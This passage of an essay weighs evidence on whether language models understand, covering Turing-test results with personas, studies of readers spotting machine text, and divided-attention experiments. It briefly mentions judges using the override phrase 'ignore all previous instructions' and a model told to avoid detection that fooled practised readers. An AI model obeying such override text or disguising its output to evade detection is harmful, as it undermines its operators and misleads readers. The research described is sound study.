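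Judges can be careless without guessing, though. A judge who notices some slang and a typing error and looks no further will keep choosing the witness who writes that way. Jones and Bergen's record of the judges' behaviour makes this worry more serious. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge sent each witness only about four. In 61% of games the judge made small talk, such as asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. They asked questions testing knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing imagined, in only 12%.

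The judges' most common reasons concerned the witness's style of writing (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). Some judges wrote only that they could "just tell". In an earlier experiment, each judge spoke to a single witness. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, which reports that experiment, also concluded that style and social manner mattered more than intelligence as traditionally understood.

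The judges who did best either said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a trick for making language models misbehave, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods work or whether the better judges happened to use them. Asking about the weather or about human experiences helped least. Language models can answer questions about experiences such as being in love because they learn from what people have written, and people have written a great deal about love.

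Some judges who were thinking quite hard still made mistakes. Several thought ELIZA was human because it was unhelpful, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". This judge had noticed how ELIZA behaved and compared it with a reasonable idea of how modern chatbots behave, but that idea didn't fit a program from the 1960s.

### What the persona changed

Adding the persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%. The neural network was the same in both cases, so whatever GPT-4.5 understood about arithmetic, weather or friendship, it presumably understood with or without an instruction to use slang. If so, the score must depend heavily on something other than understanding.

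The bottom of the table supports the same conclusion. Judges picked ELIZA as human 23% of the time, despite its simplicity, and GPT-4o 21% of the time. If a witness was one of these two, a verdict of "human" would therefore be very slight evidence that it was ELIZA, with a likelihood ratio of 0.21 / 0.23, or about 0.9, for GPT-4o. The difference could be chance, but a test of understanding should have strongly favoured GPT-4o on any account of understanding that people actually defend.

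Jones and Bergen argue that the models' need for a persona does not undermine the claim that they passed. Every program needs instructions, and a language model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They also think that the models can't have passed through simple tricks alone, because each game compares the machine directly with a real person, and to reach 50% it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with.

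This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, and it also shows that a pass means something. ELIZA could not have followed an instruction to be a shy nineteen-year-old, let alone kept it up while a stranger changed the subject. But the ability to play a part is only one of the things we might want to know about, and the test result also depends on which part is chosen. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the experiment, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so, which someone else had to tell them. The real people received no such advice, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character.

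The choice of character also matters because it can give the judge a human explanation for poor answers, as "sorry, I wasn't listening" does. In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, suggest that this made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. They liken this character to the one in the earlier single-witness experiment, where the model was instructed to be young, sassy and bad at maths.

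### More time and a quieter room

Five minutes may be too short to judge carefully, so Jones and Bergen ran a further experiment with 205 people from Prolific in which every game lasted fifteen minutes and nobody could stop early. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Tripling the length of the games did not enable judges to reliably identify the language models. The extra time may have helped judges a little, since LLaMa had scored higher (65%) with Prolific judges in the shorter games, but with about 150 games at each length, a gap of that size could easily be chance. GPT-5's lower score is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's because both the model and the game length had changed.

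Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result. They object that other experimenters imposed time limits that Turing never set as a rule, and that online experimenters can't know whether a participant is doing something else during a game, such as taking a phone call. So they seated people in supervised rooms at a university in New Zealand and let each judge talk for as long as he or she liked. Turing wanted judges who were not experts, so the researchers turned away students of computer science and philosophy. The average game took about 14 minutes. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games. The researchers also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and there judges were right in only 16 of 37.

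Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed earlier tests, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and judges who finished within five minutes were right every time. This is weak evidence in either direction, because judges chose when to stop and presumably stopped early when the answer seemed obvious. They also made only one mistake in the computer's games, which is too few to show whether length affected accuracy.

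The model and its instructions are at least as likely an explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and the researchers told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Temtsin and colleagues think their result might extend to other language models, but Jones and Bergen's table makes this doubtful, because changing the instructions was enough to turn a clear failure into a pass. To find out what time and supervision contribute, someone would have to test GPT-4.5's successors, with the slang persona, under the New Zealand conditions. Jones and Bergen list expert judges and tests lasting an hour or more as future work.

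### The same test by voice

A machine that passes a conversation test by text may not pass one in speech. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine systems that take in and produce speech, including systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They mixed these recordings with conversations between people and put them in an online game with points and a leaderboard. The 397 players made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a person.

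None of the nine systems passed. Players took the most convincing system for a human 31% of the time and the least convincing 7%. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time when the speech was in English and 70% when it was in Chinese. Players could listen to the systems but not question them, so the test measured only how the systems sounded to an audience.

The reasons the systems failed matter more here than their scores. Raters marked every conversation on 18 features. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said, but did much worse on rhythm, emotion and hesitation. They rarely said "um" or seemed to breathe, and they agreed with everything. When someone mentioned a plan to spend five days in Korea, a typical reply would call it absolutely amazing and a fantastic choice.

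The researchers also had synthetic voices read scripts, some of them lightly edited from real conversations between people. Players judged these recordings to be human less often than recordings of real conversations. Nearly all the words in the edited scripts came from people, so a verdict of "machine" could hardly count against the understanding behind them. Failing a Turing test by voice is therefore poor evidence that a system doesn't understand what it is talking about.

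### Practised and unpractised readers

People often read machine text without being able to reply, as Constantin did, so even a careful reader can't ask questions of their own. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who read transcripts of other people's Turing tests were less accurate than the original judges and did worse than chance overall. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read group discussions identified the human ones 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge.

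Practice makes a much larger difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to read short non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. Every human article had a machine-written counterpart with the same headline. Four readers never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They identified 57% of the machine articles but also mistook about 52% of the human articles for machine ones. The other five, who often used language models for writing and editing, read the same articles, identified 93% of the machine ones and mistook about 4% of the human ones.

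The likelihood ratio measures how strongly their verdicts indicate who wrote an article. When an unpractised reader says "machine", the ratio is 0.57 / 0.52, or about 1.1, so the verdict is almost no evidence. When a practised reader says it, the ratio is 0.93 / 0.04, or about 23. The five practised readers then judged 300 articles, including some by a model told to avoid the signs they looked for, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

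The unpractised readers read closely, since for every article they had to highlight the passages that decided their answer and write a paragraph of explanation. They rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5, but they paid attention to the wrong things, such as unusual words and a neutral tone. Russell and colleagues chose their practised readers after one such person had done extremely well, and nine readers are too few to say how common the skill is. Still, the gap between practised and unpractised readers is too wide to be explained by concentration.

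This may be why other studies disagree about whether experience with AI makes people better judges. Jones and Bergen found that people who often used chatbots were no better as judges, while Li, Gao and colleagues found that the players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes probably learns less about its prose than someone who edits that prose every day.

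The practised readers mostly noticed style. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. Words such as "crucial" and "testament" were common giveaways. One reader took informality as a sign of a human writer and did well until the researchers switched to o1-pro, an OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. This reader then caught only 17% of its articles, and none when the researchers also instructed it to avoid detection. The slang persona had worked on Jones and Bergen's judges in much the same way.

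So close reading could still expose a language model in 2025, at least to people with the right experience. The models in Russell and colleagues' study are now out of date, and the same five people might not do as well with the latest ones. More importantly, the faults that close reading finds have changed since 2019. Constantin found unicorns with the wrong number of horns, whereas the practised readers found that an article used "testament" and listed things in threes, which a person who understands the subject might also do. The readers mentioned no absurdities, but the articles may have contained some, since Russell and colleagues did not check them for accuracy. Models still produce absurdities, as Sonar did about the car wash, but finding one now usually takes a well-chosen question as well as a careful reader.

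### What a careful judge finds out

The inattentive judge objection is correct within limits, and even a few careless judges can make a pass much weaker evidence of understanding. In the earlier example of a demanding test, a machine passes with probability 0.9 if it understands and 0.001 if it doesn't, a ratio of 900. If one judge in ten skims and passes everything, those probabilities become 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.91, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.10. The ratio falls to about 9. Someone who began by giving the machine a 1% chance of understanding should then end at about 8% after a pass, instead of 90%.

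Replacing the careless judges with careful ones would restore the ratio only if the careful ones were looking for understanding, but in a Turing test they are looking for a person. These aims can conflict. Suppose a judge asks about an obscure point of tax law and gets a full and correct answer. An examiner testing the witness's understanding of tax law would give it credit, but a judge in a Turing test should suspect a machine, because few people picked at random could answer. Jones and Bergen found that judges who decided a witness was human because it *didn't* know something were among the most accurate. Turing anticipated this when he supposed that a machine would have to get some of its sums wrong.

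Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, says that the test strictly concerns the use of language, and that inferring intelligence from it takes two steps. Using language well is evidence of understanding it, and understanding it is evidence of intelligence. Careful judging makes us surer that a machine uses language as a person does, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is that the machine understands. The persona, the synthetic voices and the word "testament" all suggest that judges can correctly identify who is speaking for reasons that have little to do with what the speaker understands.

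Jones and Bergen now describe the test as measuring humanlikeness. A conversation would test understanding better if the judge knew that the witness was a machine and questioned it as Turing's examiner questioned the writer of the sonnet. The machine would then have no reason to hide what it knows, and the judge could ignore speech habits such as saying "um".

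## Can people give right answers without understanding what they are doing?

Even a careful judge may be talking to someone who isn't paying attention, like the man who said "yes, dear" when his wife offered him tea during the football. According to the second version of the distraction objection, his reply should not count as understanding, even though it fits.

The best evidence comes from people, since nobody doubts that they can understand things. The man knows what tea is, and the only question is whether he used that knowledge when he answered. Psychologists have studied cases like his since at least the 1880s, often with dual-task experiments, in which a person divides their attention between two things at once.

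### Solomons and Stein's automatic writing

Gertrude Stein, later a famous writer, was an undergraduate working at the Harvard Psychological Laboratory when she and Leon Solomons experimented on themselves to find out how much an ordinary person can do without being aware of it. Patients whom doctors then called hysterics sometimes seemed to have a second personality that acted without their knowledge. In *Normal Motor Automatism*, Solomons and Stein (1896) suspected that these actions were no different in kind from what anyone does out of habit.

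One of them read a story silently while writing down words that the other dictated. At first the reader took in nothing of the story, but after a few hours' practice it became easy to switch back and forth. Then, when the story was gripping, the reader sometimes found a word half written before noticing it had been dictated. These spells of complete unawareness often lasted five or six words. At other times the reader felt aware of every word but could remember none of them, even when the same sentence had come up repeatedly.

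Reading aloud gave more striking results. One person read something dull in a low voice while listening to another read an interesting story. The first reader could continue for as much as a page without noticing, and still pause in the right places. The reader's voice was flatter than usual, and now and then the reader replaced a printed word with one that sounded similar but had an absurdly different meaning. Someone listening for mistakes would have heard few. But a reader who was following the meaning would probably have noticed the absurd ones, so these rare errors are better evidence about understanding than the long stretches of correct reading.

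Solomons and Stein also let their hands write whatever came. The writing was grammatical but hardly connected. One sentence began "Hence there is no possible way of avoiding what I have spoken of" and used the phrase "the people of whom you have spoken" twice.

All this rests on what two people said about their own minds. They admitted that memory was their only test of unawareness, so they might have been aware of a word and forgotten it a moment later. June Downey and John Anderson tried a similar experiment in 1915 and reported staying aware of their writing throughout. In a 1978 magazine article about their own research, Hirst, Neisser and Spelke mention this disagreement as a reason to distrust such reports. Neither pair measured how well they followed the story or tested whether they had understood the dictated words.

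### Twenty vehicles in a row

Eighty years after Stein's experiment, Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, repeated it at Cornell University with measurements. They paid two students, Diane and John, to practise for an hour a day, five days a week, for about 17 weeks. The students read short stories silently and answered questions about them. As they read, they wrote down unrelated words that an experimenter dictated at about ten a minute, and they rarely looked at what they wrote.

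Their reading slowed sharply at first but recovered within about six weeks. In the seventh week, Diane read 331 words a minute while copying and 329 when she only read, and answered 99% of the questions correctly either way. John's speeds averaged 477 and 491. He answered 86% correctly while copying and 96% when he only read, but on a stricter test some weeks later he did as well with dictation as without it. Both made few copying mistakes. Their handwriting got worse in the first week but looked normal by the fourth.

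The researchers then changed the lists without telling Diane and John. Each list of 80 to 100 words now had 20 related words in the middle. One set was all means of transport, beginning with "trolley, skates, truck, horse, airplane". After each story, Diane and John reported any words they remembered and anything they had noticed about the list. They didn't notice when the related words were all vehicles, furniture or dwellings, and on later days they didn't notice that some of the words formed sentences. Both remembered "muddy water" from "Dogs drink muddy water" but assumed the two words had come together by accident. When the researchers showed them the lists afterwards, Diane and John found it hard to believe they had copied those words.

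Two people who copied lists with nothing to read noticed more. One noticed the category of a list at once, and the other noticed the sentences. The one kind of list that Diane and John did notice immediately was rhymes. This suggests that they were attending to how the words sounded, which is most of what someone needs to write them down.

Spelke and colleagues next told Diane and John that some lists would contain related words and asked them to interrupt whenever they noticed a group. They now caught nearly every category. On average, Diane noticed a category after hearing five of its words and John after about three. They also caught most of the sentences, Diane 42 out of 69 and John 41 out of 55. Their reading suffered for a few sessions and then recovered. In the last stage, they had to write each word's category instead of the word itself, such as "animal" when they heard the name of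 an animal. After more practice, they could do this too while reading at their normal speed.

Diane and John could recognise vehicles all along, but their written lists could not show whether they were using that ability. Someone who thinks about tractors and someone who only hears the sound of the word are about equally likely to write "tractor" correctly, so a correct copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

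Their failure to notice the vehicles is not conclusive either, because they might have understood each word as it came and never compared it with the one before. After weeks of unrelated words, they had no reason to expect a pattern. They could clearly copy words accurately without noticing that 20 in a row were vehicles, but it is less clear that the words meant nothing to them at the time.

### Learning to copy whole sentences

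Diane and John might have been switching quickly between the story and the dictation, or the copying might have been so simple that it needed no attention. Either explanation could make their achievement less impressive. *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity* (Hirst, Spelke and colleagues, 1980) tested both.

Hirst and colleagues tested whether the students were switching their attention between reading and copying. They reasoned that switching would be easiest when the next few words of the text were easy to guess. Encyclopedia articles are harder to guess than stories, so students who had learnt to switch while reading stories should have done worse with articles. All seven students who completed the training learnt to read normally while copying single words, after 35 to 50 days. Three of the four who had trained on stories then moved to encyclopedia articles with no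 loss of speed or comprehension. The fourth, Mary, slowed down and needed more practice, so she may have been switching. The experiment cannot exclude switching too fast to detect, but Hirst and colleagues consider that possibility untestable.

If the second explanation is right and copying works because it is simple, people should not be able to understand new sentences dictated to them while they read. To test this, the researchers replaced the single words with sentences such as "A rainbow appeared".

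This was difficult to learn. The first two people they tried to train had made little progress after eight weeks, and 13 more weeks of varied exercises did not help. They then recruited Mary and Tom from the earlier experiment. Tom gave up after 77 sessions. Mary succeeded with three-word sentences by her 71st session and five-word sentences by her 114th. A graduate student called Arlene joined later and took to the task almost at once. She had worked as a secretary and said she used to type from copy while talking on the telephone. She didn't master five-word sentences in the time available, so she took the tests with three-word ones.

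During training nobody asked Mary or Arlene to understand or remember what they copied. Their job was to read the stories.

### Three tests of understanding

Hirst and colleagues needed tests that someone could not pass merely by writing down sounds. For two of these tests, they compared real sentences with meaningless strings such as "Is cows glad", which they made by scrambling the sentences' words.

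The first test used copying errors. In ordinary speech we rely on context to tell "some" from "sum", or to make out a mumbled word. Someone who understands a sentence should therefore copy it more accurately than a random string. The second test used memory, since people remember sentences much better than random words. After 30 sentences or strings, the experimenter stopped the story, gave the first noun of each and asked for the rest.

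| | Sentences | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Copying errors, Arlene while reading | 27 | 58 |
| Copying errors, Mary while reading | 8 | 55 |
| Copying errors, Arlene without reading | 7 | 26 |
| Words recalled, Arlene while reading | 49 | 7 |
| Words recalled, Mary while reading | 30 | 3 |
| Words recalled, Arlene without reading | 98 | 32 |

Both women did much better with sentences. The actual amount they remembered was small, though. Over five trials Arlene could have recalled 300 words from her sentences and Mary 600, so they managed about 16% and 5%. Reading also had a cost, because Arlene copied more accurately and remembered about twice as many words from sentences when she had no story to read. (Mary had left Cornell before anyone could test her without one.)

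These two tests rule out copying by sound alone, but they don't clearly require understanding what the sentences say. After "The princess nodded her", knowledge of English grammar and of which words usually go together makes "consent" a much better guess than "cows". The same knowledge would help someone reconstruct the sentence later. Hirst and colleagues therefore claim only that Mary and Arlene responded to the sentences' structure or meaning.

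The third test, which they borrowed from earlier research on memory, is harder to pass in this way. The experimenter dictated ten groups of three sentences, each group describing one situation. For example:

"Their house burned. Everything was destroyed. Firemen arrived late."

Afterwards Mary and Arlene had to say which of 30 sentences they had copied and how confident they were. For each group, they saw one sentence that the experimenter had dictated and two new ones. One of the new sentences followed from the situation (in this case "Everything was burned") and the other did not ("Firemen were burned"). Both used words from the group, apart from small changes such as "was" to "were", so remembering individual words would not be enough to tell them apart.

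"Everything was burned" may seem more familiar just because it repeats "Everything was" from one of the dictated sentences. Some of the other groups avoid this problem. In one, the dictated sentences were "It is snowing. It's falling hard. It's not raining." "It's snowing hard" followed from these and "It's raining hard" did not. Each combines part of one dictated sentence with part of its neighbour, and "raining hard" is, if anything, the more common phrase. To find "It's snowing hard" more familiar, a person needs to have taken in what was falling, or at least the word "not".

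Hirst and colleagues scored the answers on a six-point scale, from certain that a sentence was new to certain that it was old. Both women found the dictated sentences most familiar, then the implied ones, then the unrelated ones. The difference between the implied and unrelated sentences matters most because nobody had dictated either. Over ten days of testing, chance alone would have produced a difference that large less than 2% of the time for each woman. The order was the same on the first day, when the memory test came as a surprise.

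Calling an implied sentence "old" is technically a mistake. Someone who remembered the exact sentences perfectly would have rejected the implied sentences as firmly as the unrelated ones. Mary and Arlene made the mistakes that someone who remembers the gist would make, which showed that they had combined the sentences. Mary could barely tell the implied sentences from the ones she had copied.

Four other people took the same test without reading stories. They made the same kind of mistake, and all four noticed that the sentences came in related groups of three. Mary and Arlene did not notice this, and both were surprised when the researchers told them after ten days of tests that the sentences had been related.

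### How far two people can take the argument

In Hirst and colleagues' experiment, five people tried to copy sentences or strings of words while reading. Three failed, and one of the two who succeeded had an unusual talent for the task. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what most people can do, or how long they would need. But even one clear case would refute the claim that nobody can understand sentences while reading something else.

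The cases are less clear if Mary and Arlene neglected the stories in order to listen, because then they understood the dictation by paying attention to it in the ordinary way. The evidence that they kept up their reading is good but not perfect. During the weeks of the third test, Arlene read at 573 words a minute while copying and 581 without, and understood the stories slightly better while copying. Mary's speed held up too, but she answered 58% of the comprehension questions while copying and 70% without. The researchers attributed this gap to chance. They may have been right, but with ten stories of each kind they could easily have missed a real loss.

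Mary's standard of comparison, her reading speed without dictation, had also changed. It fell from 428 words a minute at the end of her training with random strings to 315 by the third test. Arlene read more slowly with dictation (444 words a minute) than without it (551) in the weeks of the copying and recall tests. So the evidence that the women understood the dictated sentences is stronger than the evidence that understanding them did not impair their reading.

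The two women also did worse than the people who had no story to read. Their ratings differed less between the kinds of sentence, and they seldom felt sure. They seem to have understood the dictated sentences less fully than if they had listened properly.

### What counts as not paying attention?

Lucas and Bub (1981) published a comment on the experiment, objecting to the word "automatic". According to the reply by Neisser, Hirst and Spelke (1981), *Limited Capacity Theories and the Notion of Automaticity*, Lucas and Bub thought the word should mean something like "outside awareness". They cited studies in which people had taken in the meaning of words that they couldn't recall or denied having heard, and suggested that Mary and Arlene might have been doing the same.

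Neisser and colleagues agreed that this could well be so, but they had used "automatic" in a different sense. Many psychologists believed that the mind has a central mechanism with a fixed capacity, that paying attention means using this mechanism, and that automatic activities don't use it. If so, normal reading should have kept Mary's and Arlene's central mechanism fully occupied. Yet the two women understood new sentences and connected them with one another. If people can do even that automatically, it is hard to see what the central mechanism is for. Neisser and colleagues said that their experiments were never meant to show whether the women were aware of the dictated sentences as they wrote them, and that no satisfactory method existed for finding out.

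The meaning of "attention" matters because the second version of the distraction objection also depends on it. If "without attention" means "without awareness", the objection is too strong as a general rule, because Mary and Arlene connected the sentences in each group without being aware of the connection. The objection also seems too strong if "without attention" means "without using the capacity that the main task needs", although someone who still believes in a fixed capacity could say that the stories left some of it free.

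Spelke and colleagues preferred a third definition of attention, on which attending to something means extracting its meaning. On that definition nobody can understand a sentence without attending to it, so the objection is true. But it is useless, because we could not say whether the man in front of the television was attending to his wife until we knew whether he had understood her.

### Mindless reading

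Mary and Arlene had practised for weeks or months, but most people usually understand less when they aren't paying attention. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* cites an estimate that people's minds wander for 20% to 40% of their reading time. Their eyes keep moving across the page, so a casual observer would see nothing wrong.

Readers' eye movements change detectably when their minds wander. According to *Reconsidering the Mind-Wandering Reader*, they make fewer and longer stops, look back less often, and respond less to the properties of individual words. They are also worse at drawing inferences, for example about the Sherlock Holmes story *The Red-Headed League*. One explanation, the cascade model, is that processing words poorly leads readers to process sentences poorly, so they never form an adequate picture of what the text describes.

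Mind wandering has a moderate overall effect on reading comprehension. *Demotivated, but still attentive* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.21 between the two. Squaring that figure shows that mind wandering is associated with only about 4% of the variation in comprehension scores. If a reader's mind wandered, we should expect a somewhat lower score, but we shouldn't conclude that the reader understood nothing.

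It also seems to matter whether readers know their minds are wandering. *Mind wandering in reading* describes an experiment in which people who drifted off without realising it understood less, while those who knew they were drifting did not reliably understand less. But the experimenters showed the text one word at a time, so nobody could go back and reread, as people normally can.

It may be unusual to read a page aloud without noticing, as Solomons and Stein did. In *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander*, Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek (2013) had the same people read one passage aloud, read another silently and listen to a third, and interrupted them to ask whether their minds were wandering. Their minds wandered least when they read aloud and most when they listened, and they remembered least from the passage they heard.

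If we know that someone was barely listening, we should therefore think it more likely that a fitting reply came from habit. But this is only a reason to ask further questions, and the cases of Mary and Arlene show that the answers may be surprising.

### Answers from word associations

People can also pay attention and still not understand. Robin Hanson, the economist whose view of ordinary talk Constantin mentioned, wrote after eighteen years as a professor that he usually tries to teach students a deep structure of concepts, but the median student mostly learns which words go together and which combinations sound good. He calls talk produced this way "babbling". His students presumably weren't distracted when they wrote their essays, and some may have been concentrating hard on putting the right words in the right places.

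Hanson bases this on his experience of marking, not on data, so it is hard to know how many students it describes. More usefully, he finds that most students get an exam question wrong when the answer that follows from the concepts differs from the one that word associations suggest.

Suppose an economics student has learnt that high demand goes with high prices. An examiner asks what happens to the price of umbrellas when it rains all month, and the student correctly says that it goes up. The examiner then says that an umbrella factory has burned down and the price has gone up, and asks whether people will buy more umbrellas or fewer. A student who relies on the association would probably say "more". A student who understands how prices work should say "fewer", because umbrellas are now scarcer and more expensive. Only the second question can distinguish between these students, because both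 would answer the first correctly.

"Everything was burned" worked in much the same way. The researchers could tell almost nothing from correct copying about whether Mary and Arlene understood the sentences. They found out by giving the women a task that someone who had only copied the words would answer differently from someone who had understood them. This was still a behavioural test, since the researchers' evidence was marks on paper. The women's own reports would have been misleading, because they said they hadn't noticed any connection between the sentences.

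The researchers already knew that Mary and Arlene understood English, so they only had to find out whether the women were using that understanding while they read. If someone who might not understand English at all had produced the same results, the researchers would have needed more tests, because they would have had more alternative explanations to rule out.

The timing of a test matters as well. Diane and John started finding categories once the researchers asked them to look, but this didn't show that they had been taking in the meanings before. The first test of Mary and Arlene's memory was better in this respect because they didn't know it was coming. If the man's wife asks him whether he is listening, he will probably start to listen, and she will learn little about whether he heard her before. She would learn more by bringing him coffee instead of the tea and seeing whether he asks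 about it.

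## Does a wrong answer given under distraction show a lack of understanding?

Unlike the man watching football, who gets credit for an answer he never thought about, a student who sits an exam beside roadworks may lose credit for something he or she knows. The third version of the distraction objection is that we should allow for the noise when we judge the student's answers.

Linguists have made a similar allowance since the 1960s. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky wanted to describe what speakers know about their language, so he set aside distractions, shifts of attention, limits on memory and slips of the tongue, although all of these affect what people say. Linguists got the distinction between competence and performance from this book.

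Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference between performance and competence with mistakes that native speakers make. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the word is "swam". Most people also stumble over "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked", because they have to hold several unfinished phrases in mind at once. Given time, they can work out that Ross fed a cat, a dog bit the cat, and the dog barked. An English speaker who has never learnt Mandarin lacks the knowledge to understand it, so a quiet room and a second hearing would not help.

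### Infants, a chimpanzee and a crossword puzzle

Firestone asks researchers who compare machines with people to make the same allowance, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but this is poor evidence of what they know, because they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore devised a test that didn't need hands. They showed babies some objects resting on a surface and others floating in mid-air, and the babies looked measurably longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

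Sometimes a failure remains even after researchers remove an obstacle that might explain it. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak English, and having the wrong vocal tract is a reasonable explanation but not a sufficient one. Researchers tested it by bringing up a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and teaching him American Sign Language. Nim learnt some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with the same experience, and he never acquired the grammar that lets signers build complex sentences.

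Machines provide examples of both kinds. One image-recognition network labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". Nobody would call it that if asked what they saw, but the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "some grey and black bars". When Firestone and a colleague similarly restricted people to "crossword puzzle" and one or more random labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The fixed list therefore explains some of the network's odd behaviour, although agreement above chance can still be far from complete.

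No such excuse seems to work for nine image networks that other researchers trained to say whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. The networks easily learnt to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but on "same or different" they did little better than chance. Firestone points out that people had the same two answers to choose from and found the task trivial. The networks are old, and they are included here only as an example of a failure that still looks real after a search for excuses.

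### Auxiliary oversight

A language model doesn't get tired or hear roadworks, but auxiliary factors, which lie outside the capacity being tested, can still change its results. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the capacity the test is meant to measure. They think researchers apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily saying that a model succeeded without competence but seldom considering that it might have failed despite having it.

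Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor. One is a *task demand*, something the test requires besides the capacity being tested. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model is sensitive to English grammar by asking it to answer 1 if "Every child has studied" is the better sentence and 2 if "Every child have studied" is. The model then has to judge sentences and report its judgement as a number. It might be bad at this even if it follows the rule in its own writing.

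Another is a *computational bottleneck*, a limit on how much work the model can do before it answers. One experimental model can process its internal state repeatedly before it chooses a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few passes, but with more passes it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks", without any retraining or change to the sentence. More familiar models get a similar benefit from writing out intermediate steps, and developers now train some of them to do so.

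The remaining kind is *mechanistic interference*, in which one process inside the network disrupts another. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers that wrap round as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Early in training, the networks memorised answers. Later they developed a method that worked for any pair of numbers, but the memorised answers interfered with it, so the networks kept making mistakes on new sums. Their scores matched the method's accuracy only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

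A model-based account of understanding gives a reason to say that those networks understood clock addition even while they were getting it wrong, because they already contained the right procedure. This is harder to say on an ability-based account. A temporary obstacle, such as roadworks that stop in the evening, excuses wrong answers better than a permanent part of the system does, and the interference in these networks affected every sum. Had training ended a little earlier, they would have had a general method that they could never use reliably, much like a person who has Newton's law in their head and always misapplies it.

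### Asking a model, or reading its probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, introduced a way to measure how much difference one task demand makes. A researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences about the child instead of asking it which is better. Researchers had used probabilities to assess models' grammar since at least 2016. Hu and Levy added a systematic comparison between these probabilities and the answers the same models gave when asked.

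Hu and Levy tested three models from Google and three from OpenAI on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge single sentences, and compare pairs of sentences. With a few exceptions, the probabilities the models assigned to words and sentences gave better results than their answers to questions. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less closely the answers followed the probabilities. They conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

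The finding has limits. All six models are now old, and Hu and Levy asked each question without first giving examples, though examples might have helped. Their questions were about language, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that gives a wrong answer about car washes has the right answer somewhere in its probabilities. The method also needs access to those probabilities, which companies often withhold, so Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4.

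Probabilities do not rule out shortcuts either. A model might prefer "Every child has studied" only because it has often seen "child has" and rarely "child have". Another of Hu and Levy's examples, "The keys to the cabinet", is a better test. A model that relied on neighbouring words would continue with "is", because "cabinet" is singular, while one that tracked the subject should continue with "are".

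### Where does Ed think his keys are?

A *base model* has learnt only to predict text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that a base model might fail a test because it can't produce the required kind of answer, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings to a text.

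Psychologists use the false-belief test to see whether a child can keep track of what somebody else wrongly believes. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave a test of this kind to 17 models. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed sees her do it in only half the versions. The story breaks off at "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "hall" and "study". They used 12 stories in 16 versions each and varied the order in which the two places appeared, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the last one.

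Scoring by probabilities can be generous. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to similar stories, computes

log₂( p(start) / p(end) )

where "start" is the first location and "end" is the one the object moved to. Any value above zero counts as choosing the start. A model that gave "hall" a probability of 0.011 and "study" 0.010 would therefore get full marks for "hall", although it would nearly always have written something else.

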